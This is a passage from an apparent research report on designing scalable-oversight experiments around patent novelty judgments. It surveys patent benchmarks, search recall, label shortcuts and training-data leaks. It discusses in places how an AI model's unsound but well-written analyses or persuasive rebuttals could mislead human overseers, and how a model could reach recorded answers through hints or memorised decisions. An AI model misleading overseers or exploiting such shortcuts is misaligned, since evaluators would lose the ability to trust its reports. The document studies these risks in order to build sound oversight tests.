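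The result has two limits. First, the researchers ran this test only on the smaller model, and a stronger one might make better use of the passages. Second, the examiner chose the passages for the original claim. The applicant added the deciding feature of a granted claim later, and the examiner had cited nothing for it. No set of passages can prove that a feature is missing from the rest of the document, so the examiner's passages could help only indirectly with the granted claims, which were half of the total.

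The models also did not have the application's description, where an examiner would look for the meaning of a word like "display". Some of their errors may therefore be reasonable readings of claims whose terms the applicant defined in that description.

### Arguments between examiner and applicant

The datasets so far contain the examiner's side of the case. *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 recent US cases, with every office action, applicant reply and version of the claims. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones, had to write the next office action or the applicant's next reply.

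The researchers compared the decisions in model-written office actions with the examiners' decisions, and the best models matched 50 to 53 per cent of the time. Allowances make up 45 per cent of the office actions in the dataset, so a model that always allowed the application would have done almost as well. The models had to choose between several kinds of decision, including final and non-final rejections, and the choice between those two depends partly on how far the procedure has gone.

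Giving the models the references did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini made the right decision 51.4 per cent of the time with no prior art and 50 per cent with the references from the real case. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved slightly, from 47.6 to 49.7 per cent. A model without references cannot compare the claim with them, so these scores probably depend more on the models' tendency to allow or reject than on their reading of the documents. The models' office actions omitted 40.3 per cent of the real novelty rejections, and the researchers put the rate of unfounded novelty rejections at 47.5 per cent.

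The models also rejected claims too often, the opposite of the bias that Ikoma and Mitamura found. In FiNE-Patents, the share of claims that models called novel ranged from 3 to 88 per cent, depending on the model and the method. Experimenters cannot assume which way an AI adviser will lean, so they need to measure its bias in a pilot that uses the same prompt and model as the experiment.

PatRe's scores for writing quality are more relevant to oversight. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded each text from 1 to 10. With the real references available, GPT-5-mini's office actions scored 7.8 for both clarity and style, but 3.1 for soundness. An overseer who judged by the prose would accept many of these analyses. Ordinary model errors therefore seem convincing enough for an oversight test, even when the model isn't told to deceive.

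The same model's replies for the applicant scored 8.7 for soundness. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are better at answering objections than at finding them. This is encouraging for debate, because an AI that is poor at finding objections may still be good at rebutting them. It is also a risk, because a skilful reply to a correct objection makes the judge's job harder. The grades do not show how often the model was defending a claim that was in fact new. Three human experts also graded some of the texts, and their grades correlated with the AI's at 0.68 and with one another's at 0.73.

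The real replies in PatRe may be more valuable to an experimenter than the models' versions because they come from professionals who had read the same references as the examiner and disagreed. An overseer could read the examiner's objection and the applicant's answer and decide who was right, with the next office action as the label. However, the dataset records only 202 novelty rejections, and almost every case ended in an allowance, so an overseer who noticed this could score well by always siding with the applicant. An allowance may also follow an amendment, and then it does not show that the applicant's argument was correct.

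### Predicting appeals and trials

Decisions by the Patent Trial and Appeal Board provide labels from a second decision-maker, but the datasets built on them contain less information about prior art. *PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 15,482 of the Board's decisions on appeals by applicants. Its full name, "Patent InvaLidatiOn Trial Benchmark", is misleading because the dataset has no inter partes reviews or other trials over granted patents.

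The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the sentences of each decision into the applicant's arguments, the examiner's findings, the Board's own opinion and background facts. The models being tested received only the arguments and the findings, about 300 words of each. They had to predict which legal issues were in dispute, which procedural rules the Board would cite, and whether it would affirm or reverse the examiner.

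The best model, OpenAI's o3, predicted 60.9 per cent of the outcomes correctly. Solar Pro 2 got 54 per cent, with a pattern of scores close to what always giving the most common answer would produce. If Solar Pro 2 was doing that, o3 beat a constant guess by about seven percentage points. Adding the text of the claims to the input did not help o3, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 49 to 38 per cent.

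A model in this test never reads the earlier document. It has to guess from two short summaries which side the Board found more convincing, so a good score would show that it can predict the Board's decisions, but not necessarily that it can judge novelty. The Board wrote both summaries when writing up a decision it had already made, and may have described the losing argument less favourably. Nobody checked by hand whether the sorting had removed all of the Board's opinion. The label also covers the whole appeal, which can involve twenty claims and several grounds of rejection.

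Earlier studies, which Jang and colleagues summarise, tried to predict the results of challenges to granted patents. Most of them relied on features that have little to do with any comparison between a claim and a reference:

- David Winer (2017) used standard machine-learning classifiers to predict whether the office would open a post-grant review and whether the patent would fall.
- Brian Love, Shawn Miller and Shawn Ambwani (2019) predicted whether the office would open an inter partes review, from such things as the length of the description and the number of different words in the first independent claim.
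- Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gail Rosen (2022) predicted the same decision from the patent owner's preliminary response and the text of decisions.

A decision to open a review is a weak label for novelty. The length of a patent's description may help predict that decision, because long descriptions are common in some industries or among some kinds of owner, but an overseer cannot use length to find a mistake in a claim chart.

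### Newer models and expert claim charts

The closest match to the overseer's task is a set of 30 claim-charting exercises in *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which tested seven recent models on 510 patent tasks. The researchers work for PatSnap, which sells patent search software. In each exercise, the model receives a patent or other technical text and the documents to compare it with. It has to list the technical features, decide whether each one is disclosed, and cite and explain the evidence. Patent specialists wrote the reference answers, which identify the specific words that disclose a feature, and a second specialist reviewed each case.

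Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 55.1 out of 100, and several other combinations of model and software came within two points. The score is an F1 that measures how well the model's comparisons match the specialists'. Most models were better at listing features than at matching them to evidence. In one set-up, the gap was 17 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18.5 for Claude Opus 5. PANORAMA and FiNE-Patents found the same weakness in older models, although their scores cannot be compared directly with these because the documents and scoring differ.

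Many of the lowest scores in the benchmark are largely due to technical failures, because a model that crashes or produces an unreadable chart gets zero for that case. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 53 and 55 with three of the four programs the researchers used to run it, and 12.7 with the fourth, where it delivered a usable chart in only five of the thirty cases. An experimenter choosing an AI adviser should check the completion rate before concluding that a model cannot map prior art.

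The specialists' charts have no official rulings. The same benchmark has 80 cases drawn from Chinese invalidation decisions and the US Board's final written decisions in inter partes reviews. Hu and colleagues recorded the legal grounds, the combinations of documents, the affected claims and the reasoning for each case. But the task in these cases is to search for the documents, and they do not include feature-by-feature charts. An experimenter who wants a chart and a ruling for the same claim would have to combine the two kinds of data.

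### Choosing a dataset

| Dataset | Size and source of labels | Question it suits | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikoma and Mitamura | 3,975 US patents; first rejection and later allowance | Is the claim novel over these passages? | Labels for single features, drawings, the rest of the reference |
| PANORAMA, by Lim and colleagues | 8,143 US applications; first rejection and allowance | Is the claim novel, given the full documents and drawings? | Passages sorted by feature, the applicant's replies |
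| FiNE-Patents, by Knappich and colleagues | 3,658 European claims; search opinion and granted text | Which passage discloses this feature, and which feature is new? | Passages for features the examiner left uncited, the applicant's arguments |
| PatRe, by Wang and colleagues | 480 US cases; every office action | Is the examiner or the applicant right? | Verdicts on single features, cases that ended in refusal |
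| PILOT-Bench, by Jang and colleagues | 15,482 US appeals; the Board's decision | Will the Board uphold the rejection? | Prior art in the model's input, an outcome for each claim |
| PatentAgentBench charts, by Hu and colleagues | 30 cases; patent specialists | Is each row of this chart right? | An official decision, enough cases to compare methods |

FiNE-Patents is the best dataset for a first experiment on prior-art mapping. It is the only large dataset here that links individual features to passages, and its test set alone has 1,844 claims. The experimenter should add each application's description, so that the overseer can look up what disputed words mean, and have patent professionals check the chosen cases. PANORAMA is better for inventions that are hard to understand without drawings, or for fields outside computing and communications. PatRe suits an experiment on debate if the experimenter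 selects cases in which the applicant argued for an unchanged claim.

None of these datasets includes a reliable measure of human performance. The only human result, from Ikoma and Mitamura, is based on a single reader, and both Lim and colleagues and Knappich and colleagues list expert performance as a question for later work. Most of the published model scores also come from small or old systems. The experimenter therefore needs to run a pilot before the main experiment, in which overseers and a current model each judge the same claims alone. If the model is not clearly better, the cases are unsuitable for sandwiching, however good their labels are.

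An experimenter who wants labels that are decided only after the experiment will have to collect new cases, because every decision in these datasets is already public. Pending appeals by applicants are the most practical source. The experimenter can present both sides' arguments, as PILOT-Bench does, but should take them from the parties' own briefs and add the claim and the reference. The experimenter should also keep only appeals in which novelty is the deciding issue.

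Inter partes reviews would supply fewer cases but better material. Challengers' petitions contain claim charts written by skilled advocates, and linking each petition to the owner's response and the final written decision would show which charts the Board rejected. An experimenter could use the rejected charts to test whether overseers can resist a persuasive but wrong analysis, before asking them to judge an AI's analysis.

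## Testing whether an AI can find the prior art itself

In the datasets described so far, the experimenter gives the AI the earlier document. A real examiner has to find it first, and so will an AI that takes over the whole job. Adding search makes the test more realistic, but it also makes a verdict of "novel" much harder to check.

### Why an empty search is hard to check

Suppose the AI finds reference R and reports that paragraph 21 discloses a display on the lid. The overseer can check this by reading paragraph 21, though they may still misjudge what "display" means. If the AI instead reports that no earlier document discloses the cup, the overseer cannot confirm this without searching again, because the report is correct only if the cup is missing from every document the AI dismissed, skipped or never saw.

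In their review *Patent Retrieval* (2017), Shalaby and Zadrozny call it infeasible to search all prior art, because it includes everything published, in print or electronically, in every language. According to *Scope of the search*, part of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners, even a thorough search "cannot always be 100% complete", because all retrieval systems are imperfect.

An empty search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the searcher is. Suppose that half of all claims are not new, that the AI finds a document defeating such a claim with probability *r*, and that it never raises a false alarm. When it finds nothing, the probability that the claim is nevertheless not new is

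(1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*).

An overseer who accepted every "novel" verdict from the AI would be wrong about 9 per cent of the time if *r* were 0.9 and 33 per cent of the time if *r* were 0.5, however well the AI had read the documents it found. The overseer therefore needs an estimate of *r*. A single search log can't provide one, but an oversight method can help by having a second AI look for what the first one missed.

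### Scoring a search against citations

Researchers usually test how well a system searches by hiding the examiner's citations and counting how many the system finds. Recall is the share of the cited documents that the system returns. Precision is the share of the returned documents that the examiner cited.

The best-known early test of this kind was CLEF-IP, a series of European research competitions that ran from 2009 to 2013. *CLEF-IP 2009* (Roda, Tait and colleagues, 2009) describes the first competition, in which fifteen teams took part. Each team received up to 10,000 patents and had to search about a million European patents for the prior art for each one. A program scored the results against the citations in the European Patent Office's files, which came from applicants, examiners and, in some cases, opponents.

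Patrice Lopez, who worked at the office, entered the competition with Laurent Romary. In *Multiple Retrieval Models and Regression Models for Prior Art Search* (2009), they explain why the task was in some ways easier than an examiner's. The teams started from granted patents. Applicants had already rewritten the claims around the prior art, and the descriptions often named the closest document. Of the 10,000 patents in the largest test set, 4,407 named at least one patent from the collection in their descriptions, and two thirds of the patents they named were correct answers. Copying out those names would have found more than a fifth of the correct answers for the 4,407 patents. In 2010, the organisers switched to applications as filed.

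The task was harder in other ways. The teams had no drawings, which examiners look at first in fields such as mechanics, and no search reports from other offices. The collection also lacked journal articles, which made up more than 60 per cent of the office's citations in biotechnology.

### PatEx-Bench

The group that built PatRe has since published PatEx-Bench, a test for AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *Novel or Not?*, October 2026). The agent receives one of 1,000 applications and has to write the first office action. It can search more than a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers by exact keywords, by a keyword ranking or by similarity of meaning. It opens promising documents and selects the references it will rely on, all within 50 steps.

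The researchers measured recall of the examiner's references in the search results, in the documents the agent opened, and in the documents it finally selected. They tested thirteen models, including a small one of their own called PatEx-Agent. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Decision matches the examiner's | Recall in search results | Recall in opened documents | Recall in final selection |
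|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6 | 35.5 | 21.8 | 19.5 |
| PatEx-Agent (4 billion parameters) | 82.9 | 38.7 | 23.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, from which PatEx-Agent was trained | 69.7 | 23.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best recall at every stage. About half of the examiner's references never appeared in its search results. It lost another 13 percentage points of recall by not opening documents that did appear, and only 3 by opening a document and then leaving it out. An overseer with the search log could catch the last two kinds of loss but not the first, because references that never appeared in the results aren't in the log.

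A small model trained on search records can outperform a much larger one at finding prior art. Wang and colleagues trained PatEx-Agent on about 3,000 search records that a larger model had produced, and its recall in search results rose from 23.2 to 38.7 per cent. Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger than PatEx-Agent, reached 30.4 per cent.

The agents also did not clearly beat a much simpler method. PatEmbed-Large, a small model that converts patents into lists of numbers and ranks them by similarity, had 46.0 per cent of the examiner's patents in its first 100 results, compared with 45.7 per cent in the first 100 patents of Claude Opus 5's search. The agent's own similarity tool was a weaker model that reached 31.9 per cent by itself, so the agent's choice of queries did help. Giving the agent a specialised ranking model would probably strengthen its search but may not improve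 its final selection. With such a model, Qwen3.5-4B found slightly more of the examiner's references but selected slightly fewer.

All these recall figures depend on how many documents the system has to search, so they mean little without the size of the collection. In *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings* (2026), Djemmal, Zuo and colleagues tested the same PatEmbed-Large on a collection of 75,000 patents, and it placed about 80 per cent of the correct answers in its first 100 results. Spangher and colleagues' program searched some 20 million US patent documents and found only 21 per cent of examiners' citations. The three tests also differ in other ways.

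### Right decisions without the right documents

A model can evidently match the examiner's decision without finding most of the examiner's references. Ten of the thirteen models matched between 82 and 88 per cent of decisions, but their recall of the examiner's references in the final selection ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B matched the decision slightly more often than Claude Opus 5 did, but selected far fewer of the examiner's references.

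The likely explanation is that most first office actions are rejections. In Lemley and Sampat's sample of US applications from 2001, 82 per cent of those that succeeded had first received a rejection. If about three quarters of applications succeed, and nearly all the others also began with a rejection, the share of first decisions that are rejections is roughly

0.75 × 82 + 0.25 × 100 ≈ 87 per cent.

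A program that always answered "reject" would match the examiner in about 87 per cent of such cases, as often as the best models in PatEx-Bench do. This baseline is rough, because the benchmark's applications are more recent and may contain a different mix, but it is close enough to the models' scores that 87 per cent cannot count as evidence of skill.

The mix of rejected and allowed applications depends on where the cases come from. Lu and colleagues' dataset of office actions, for example, contains no allowances, so "reject" would be the correct answer for every case taken from it. An experimenter should report accuracy separately for applications the examiner rejected and those the examiner allowed, then average the two scores. A program that always rejects would score 100 per cent on the first group and zero on the second, and its average of 50 per cent would be no better than guessing.

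### When low recall is not poor work

Recall, by contrast, can make good work look bad. Lopez and Romary explain that an examiner typically stops searching after finding a very good X document, meaning one that defeats the claim alone. The examiner needs only enough to support an argument, not every relevant document. A system gets no credit for finding a better document that was too obscure for the examiner to come across.

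In the cup example, the examiner cites R, whose lamp may or may not count as a display. The AI finds a Korean application that shows a cup with a double wall, a sensor in the base and a screen on the lid. With this application, novelty can be decided without arguing over what "display" means, but the AI's recall is zero because R is not on its list.

Small answer lists make the problem worse. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested 22 models on patents for assistive technology. The median patent had just one correct answer in the collection, so a model that missed it scored zero on that patent, whatever else it found.

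Djemmal and colleagues, several of whom work for the patent search company Questel, try to correct for this by reporting, alongside recall, the share of top results that have a classification code in common with the application. This detects a search in the wrong field, but a shared code is very weak evidence that a document discloses a claim, since every cup with a lid might have the same one. The measure may also penalise the most valuable finds, which are relevant patents from a different technology class. These are hard to find, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney's models did 55 to 65 per cent worse when the cited patent belonged to a different class.

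Recall is also too strict a measure for novelty, because one document that discloses the whole claim is enough to show that the claim is not novel. An AI that finds such a document and stops has done what the examiner would do. A more suitable score is the share of non-novel claims for which the AI found at least one such document. This share is the *r* in the formula above. To measure it, somebody has to judge the documents that the examiner never cited.

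### What a patent attorney found

Helmers, Horn and colleagues (2019) collected such judgments on a small scale in *Automating the search for a patent's prior art*. They paired each of ten medical patent documents published in 2015 with the patents it cited and with uncited patents chosen for high, medium or low similarity to its text. A patent attorney then labelled each of the 450 pairs as relevant or irrelevant.

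| | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney: relevant | 65 | 18 |
| Attorney: irrelevant | 86 | 281 |

The attorney's labels agreed with the citations on 346 pairs, or 77 per cent. Most of that agreement came from uncited patents that were plainly irrelevant, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.42. The attorney judged more than half of the cited patents irrelevant. Helmers and colleagues attribute this partly to the long lists that applicants submit to the US office.

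The 18 relevant patents that nobody had cited matter more here. One of them and the later application both describe a rigid bar that joins two vertebrae and is held by anchors screwed into the bone. But the application uses the terms "connecting bar" and "bone anchoring member", while the earlier patent uses "elongate fusion member" and "connecting member". A keyword search for the application's terms could easily miss the patent. The researchers' program compared the full texts and gave the pair a high similarity score.

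If the attorney was right, a perfect search of these 450 pairs would have returned only the 83 relevant patents. Its recall, scored against the citations, would have been 65 out of 151, or 43 per cent. The effect should be smaller in PatEx-Bench, which uses the examiner's references and so avoids most of the irrelevant patents that applicants cite. But nobody knows what a perfect searcher would score there, so it is impossible to tell how much of Claude Opus 5's shortfall is due to poor searching.

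The study is too small to give a general rate of missed prior art. It covers ten patents in one field, and the researchers chose the uncited patents by similarity score, not at random. They treated the attorney's labels as correct without measuring how often a second attorney would agree, and the labellers were among the paper's authors. "Relevant" is also a looser standard than "discloses every feature", so some of the 18 might not have changed any decision. But the examiner may also have missed documents outside the 450 pairs.

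### Pooling the references

Information retrieval researchers have a standard remedy for incomplete answer lists, called pooling. Adapted to patents, it would work like this:

1. Run several different searches for each claim, such as two AI agents from different developers, a similarity ranking and a professional searcher. Take each one's best ten or twenty documents and add the examiner's references.
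2. Merge the lists. Treat applications for the same invention in different countries as one document, so that a system gets credit for finding the Japanese version of a reference that the examiner cited in English.
3. Remove every sign of who found or cited each document, and shuffle them. The examiner's references stay in the pile, because an expert who knew that every document in it was uncited might expect them all to be irrelevant.
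4. Ask patent professionals to fill in a claim chart for each document and record whether it discloses all of the claim, part of it or none. Have a second professional repeat a sample.
5. Calculate each system's score twice, once against the examiner's citations and once against the experts' judgments, and publish both.

Suppose the examiner cited four documents and the AI selected five, two of which match. The AI's recall against the citations is 50 per cent. Experts then judge that three of the examiner's four documents are relevant, including both matches, and so are three documents that the examiner did not cite. The AI had selected two of the three uncited documents, so it found four of the six relevant documents, or 67 per cent. The examiner found three, or 50 per cent. The score against citations remains useful because anyone can easily reproduce it and compare it with earlier work.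 The gap between the AI's two scores measures how much relevant prior art the citations leave out.

The pool can also give a rough estimate of how many relevant documents every search missed. If one system finds six relevant documents, another finds five, and three are the same, the two have found eight between them. If they search independently, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, so about two are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. But search systems are seldom independent. Two systems that both fail on unusual wording will find the same easy documents, and the estimate will be too low. This is a good reason to include a human searcher or a system that works from drawings.

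Expert judgments are expensive, so experimenters have to use fewer cases. In 2009 TREC-CHEM, a similar competition for chemical patents, used citations to score prior-art searches for 1,000 patents. According to Shalaby and Zadrozny, a separate task that relied on judgments by experts and chemistry students had only 18 topics. Even fifty claims with twenty uncited documents each would require 1,000 claim charts. An experimenter could save work by first asking for a quick yes or no on whether each document comes close to the claim, and charting only those that do. Anyone who later tests a new system must also get judgments on any unjudged documents it returns, or the system will lose points for finding prior art that was missing from the original pool.

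### Which documents count as prior art

PatEx-Bench limits the search to documents published before the application's filing date. This rule is easy to program and usually right, but it differs from patent law in several situations. Suppose the inventor of the cup files a first application in Germany in November 2023, then files an American one in March 2024 that claims the benefit of the German date.

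| Document | Simple date filter | US law |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's US application for the same cup, filed in August 2023 and published in February 2025 | Leaves it out | Prior art, because the rival filed first |
| The inventor's own website, September 2023 | Lets it in | Not prior art, because the inventor disclosed it less than a year before filing |
| A magazine article by someone else, January 2024 | Lets it in | Not prior art, because the claim's effective date is November 2023 |

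The rival's application is the most serious omission for a novelty test. In Europe, an earlier application that was still unpublished on the relevant date counts against novelty but is not considered for obviousness, so a test that leaves out such applications loses documents that matter only to novelty. An examiner working on the case a year or two later can find and cite such an application. If the filter has removed it from the collection, no AI can find it, and the AI's measured recall will fall even though it followed the rules of the test.

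Moving the cut-off to the earliest date in the file would exclude the magazine article, but this would be wrong for some claims. If the German application did not mention a display on the lid, a claim to that feature has only the March 2024 date, so the January article counts against it. The correct date can therefore differ between two claims of the same patent.

An experimenter should determine each claim's effective date and admit both documents published before that date and patent applications filed before it but published later. Under US law, the second group includes US applications and international ones that designate the United States. Under the European Patent Convention, it includes European applications. Someone then has to check by hand for the inventor's own disclosures, because a program cannot reliably tell whether an article came from the inventor or a competitor.

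The answer list needs the same check. Djemmal and colleagues count a patent as a correct answer if it cites the patent in question or is cited by it. This makes sense for measuring whether two patents are similar, but a patent that cites the cup patent was almost certainly written after it, so it cannot show that the cup was not new.

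## Removing shortcuts, leaked answers and hindsight

An AI or an overseer may reach the recorded answer without comparing the claim with the prior art, even when the experimenter has supplied the right versions of both. The wording of the claim or the choice of passages can provide clues to the answer. The AI may also have read the decision in training, or the overseer may know something about the dispute. An experimenter has to check for each of these problems before the experiment. The claim text comes first because checking it takes little effort and the published datasets perform poorly on this check.

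### Hints in the claim text

Most datasets take their "not novel" claims from original applications and their "novel" claims from granted patents. The granted claims are longer because applicants add words to overcome objections. In the training data that Ikoma and Mitamura collected, the novel claims averaged 216 words and the others 112. If the lengths in each group roughly follow a bell curve, labelling every claim over 155 words novel and the rest not novel will be right about 75 per cent of the time.

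The researchers balanced the lengths in their training and validation data but not in their test set. Length could therefore account for all of the 72.9 per cent that GPT-4o scored without the passages. Worked examples may have taught the models what to look for. From the claim alone, Llama 3 70B got at most 55 per cent right without examples and 70 per cent with two examples, one novel and one not.

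Granted claims also contain more reference numerals, the numbers in brackets that link a claim to the drawings, as in "a cup (10) with a display (14)". Knappich and colleagues counted 12.1 numerals in the average granted claim in their European data and 0.3 in the average original claim. They deleted the numerals and balanced the claim lengths, but a baseline that read only the claim still beat every model that read the prior art. The baseline was BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they had trained to predict novelty.

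A simpler statistical model, whose workings can be inspected, showed which hints remained. It scored 66.3 per cent by relying on phrases that narrow a claim, such as "wherein" and "characterized", and on the technical field, the number of features and the punctuation. A claim to a cup "wherein the display is a screen" looks like an amended claim even to someone who has never seen reference R. The same problem appears in PANORAMA, where a claim-only model beat most of the prompted language models.

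Every experimenter should therefore train a claim-only baseline. On 400 test claims, half of them novel, guessing will nearly always score between 45 and 55 per cent, so a score above 55 per cent means the claims' wording contains clues to the answer. A few people should also judge the claims without the reference, because they may notice hints that a program misses.

Balancing the lengths breaks up most of the natural pairs of original and amended claims. Of the roughly 4,400 applications that Knappich and colleagues began with, only 495 still have both versions in the final dataset.

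### Whether a model uses the hints

A dataset can contain hints that a particular AI doesn't use. To test whether a model relies on them, Knappich and colleagues built an adversarial test set. They kept only the test claims that BERT had misclassified, then dropped some at random until half were novel, which left 278. The usual hints point to the wrong answer on these claims, so a model that depends on those hints should do much worse here than on the full test set.

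| Model | Full test set (% correct) | Adversarial set (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, claim only | 75.2 | 0, by construction |
| Simpler statistical model, claim only | 66.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, claim only | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, single step | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, single step | 69.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, feature by feature | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The simpler model's score fell sharply, but the language models scored about the same on both sets. The researchers conclude that the language models do not rely on these hints. With 278 claims, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way, so the largest model's four-point drop could be chance or a slight reliance on the hints. The researchers advise against using the set to rank models.

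The result applies to models that had seen no labelled examples. Llama's improvement in the American study suggests that even two examples may change a model's behaviour. The adversarial set also detects only the hints that BERT learned, and it tests the AI but not the overseer. A person who is told the correct answer after each case may soon learn that long claims full of "wherein" tend to be novel, so overseers should get no feedback until they have finished.

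A more direct check is to take the reference away from the AI and see how much its accuracy falls. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61.4 to 53.7 per cent, so reading the reference added about eight points. If accuracy stays the same or rises, as GPT-4o's did in the American study, the test is not measuring prior-art mapping.

### Hints in the passages

The length of the cited text can also reveal the label. Blume and colleagues found that 30 per cent of A citations in European search reports referred to fewer than 3,000 characters of text, compared with 19 per cent of X citations. Examiners presumably cite more of a document when they must show that it contains the whole claim. A program that answered "A" for short citations and "X" for all others would be right 55.5 per cent of the time on an even mix of the two. That is a small advantage over guessing, but GPT-4o, given the full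 text of both documents, picked out the X document only 59 per cent of the time.

Category A citations were also slightly more likely than category X citations to refer to European applications. Blume and colleagues warn that a model could learn such differences and be useless in practice. When they trained their own model, they added pairs in which the A passage was the better match and the other passage was an X citation against a different claim. This kept the model from succeeding just by learning what X passages look like. In an oversight test, it is simpler to show the whole reference in every case.

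Unrelated documents make the test far too easy. The same researchers' model distinguished X documents from random ones 99.6 per cent of the time, but from A documents only 63 per cent of the time. Creating "novel" cases by pairing claims with random patents therefore tests whether the overseer can recognise the topic. PANORAMA's use of random paragraphs from the same file is a milder form of this problem.

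The order of the documents can also affect the verdict. When GPT-4o had to choose between two patent applications without seeing their text, it chose the one named first 65.5 per cent of the time. The experimenter should shuffle the order, then swap it on a sample of cases and check that the verdicts stay the same.

Ikoma and Mitamura's design avoids most hints of this kind because all the passages come from first rejections. The passages averaged 903 words for the claims that were not novel and 917 for the novel ones. An experimenter can check any other design by training a classifier on the passages without the claims. If it predicts novelty better than chance, the passages contain a hint.

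### Answers that are already public

Patent offices publish their files, so an AI may have seen the answer in training. Even if it never read the examiner's opinion, a model that remembers the text of a granted patent can recognise the granted claim and infer the label "novel".

Knappich and colleagues looked for such leaks in the largest training collection that outsiders can search, the 4.6 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) used to train the open model OLMo 2. They first searched for "The subject-matter of claim", a phrase that appears in most European search opinions. Only 58 documents contained it, most of them European appeal proceedings, and none was a search opinion. They then searched for the first five words of each of 100 claims from their dataset, read the matches and found none of the claims.

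This is reassuring about OLMo 2, but the researchers tested Qwen models, whose training data nobody outside the company can search. Even for OLMo 2, finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with up to about 3 per cent of the claims having leaked. A search for exact words also misses translations and summaries. The researchers recommend splitting the cases by date as a further check.

In a time split, the experimenter compares the AI's accuracy on decisions made before its training data ends with its accuracy on later ones. A sharp drop suggests that the AI remembered the earlier answers, though the later cases may simply be harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before both groups of decisions can help to distinguish these explanations. If the older model's accuracy doesn't drop, memory is the likelier one. The date that counts for each case is when anything revealing the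 answer first became public. For a 2026 Board ruling, that might be the date of a 2023 European opinion on the same invention.

The description of the invention can also leak the answer. Overseers need it to interpret words such as "display", but applicants often revise it before grant. In Knappich and colleagues' data, the descriptions in granted patents mentioned the closest earlier document 0.75 times on average, while the original descriptions almost never did. An overseer who saw that document mentioned there could guess that the claim was the amended one. The experimenter should always supply the description as filed.

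Web access defeats all these precautions, because an AI with a browser or an overseer with a phone can open the official file. The experimenter should supply every document from a local copy, remove patent numbers and names, and have overseers work on computers without internet access. An analysis that contains a fact missing from the materials is a sign of a leak. For example, if the AI writes that the cup's display "shows the temperature in degrees" when those words appear only in a later amendment, it has seen the file.

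The decision in a pending case cannot leak because it does not exist yet. The experimenter can deposit dated copies of the AI's analysis and the overseer's verdict with a third party, or publish a hash of each, so that any later change can be detected. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file produces a different code. The experimenter has to drop any verdict dated after the answer became public.

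### Labels that AI helped to produce

Using new decisions solves the problem of leaks, but examiners now use AI too. If the examiner's AI and the AI under test make the same mistake, the wrong answer will match the label and count as correct.

The US patent office (USPTO) gave some examiners an AI search tool called "More Like This" in March 2020, according to IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025). It finds documents similar to one the examiner has already chosen. In September 2022, examiners began using Similarity Search, which takes the application's text as the query. USPTO said at the time that it supplemented other search tools and that examiners were free to ignore its results. In October 2025, the office began requiring examiners to use it for all applications except design applications, according to Hanlon's *Advance Notice of Change to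 the MPEP* (2025).

That month the office also began a pilot programme, ASAP!, in which an AI sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten documents before examination starts. Examiners will also consider the listed documents, according to the National Law Review. The pilot has affected few labels so far. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) reports that the office had granted 76 requests to join by mid-April 2026, although it had room for 3,200. One participating attorney complained that seven of the ten documents were irrelevant and the other three barely relevant.

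These tools find documents, but the office also plans to use AI for the comparison itself. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of an April webinar by the office, says that examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination. Supervisors had been testing a tool since the summer of 2025, and the office planned pilots within a year, including one that maps claims to citations. In August, a Stanford Law School notice for a talk by Barry Schindler, the acting patents commissioner, mentioned the office's "examination-specific AI tool". Graham's *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (2026) reported that Schindler spoke in October of giving examiners AI agents. Experimenters should therefore allow for the possibility that future office actions may contain AI-drafted claim charts.

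Blume and colleagues report that the European Patent Office has trained search models on the X and A citations in its own search reports. If examiners rely on such a model, their new citations will tend to resemble the old ones, and an AI trained on the same citations will look better in the test than it is.

How much an examiner's use of AI matters depends on what the test asks. If the experimenter supplies the reference, an AI search tool affects which cases enter the test but not whether the reference discloses the claim. If the AI under test has to find the reference itself, it may get credit for resembling the office's tool. If an AI drafts the examiner's chart, the label itself is in doubt. Suppose the description of the cup defines a display as a screen, but the examiner's AI and the tested AI both match the display with R's lamp. If the examiner approves the draft, an overseer who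 correctly objects will be marked wrong.

The official file helps to show whether the tested AI misses the same documents as the examiner's AI search tool, Similarity Search. Hanlon's memo requires examiners to record their AI searches, and the printed search history lists each query with every document it retrieved. The experimenter can therefore separate the examiner's references that Similarity Search found from those it did not. If the tested AI finds far more of the first group than of the second, the two systems may also miss the same documents. But some documents are easy for anyone to find, so a professional searcher who doesn't use AI should try the same cases. The gap suggests a shared weakness only if it is much smaller for the human.

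To check for mapping errors, patent professionals who haven't seen either answer should chart a sample of cases in which the tested AI and the examiner agree. The sample should include decisions from before and after examiners got the drafting tool. If their charts contradict more of the agreed answers in the later group, the tool has probably introduced shared errors. A rise in agreement between the AI and the examiners would not be enough to show this, because it would also occur if both had improved.

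Decisions from before March 2020 are free of these particular tools, but a current AI is more likely to have read them because they have been public longer. No choice of date removes both problems, so an experimenter who uses recent decisions to avoid leaks has to pay for the professionals' check.

### What the overseer knows about the dispute

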